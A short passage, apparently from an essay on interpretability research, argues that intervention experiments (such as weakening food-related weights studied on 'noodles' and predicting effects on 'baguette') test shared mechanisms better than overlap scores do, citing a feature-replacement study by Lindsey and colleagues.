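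An overlap score means little without its unit, as the sceptics say, but the choice of unit cannot determine what happens when someone changes the network. Suppose researchers study only "noodles", find the weights that respond to food, and weaken them. The model's behaviour on "baguette" should then change by a predictable amount if it uses the same mechanism for that word, and stay the same if it uses a separate one, whichever basis the researchers prefer. Lindsey and colleagues ran a test much like this when they replaced a feature they knew from addition problems and correctly predicted the year the model would then give in a journal citation. Few studies that report overlap between tasks include such a prediction.
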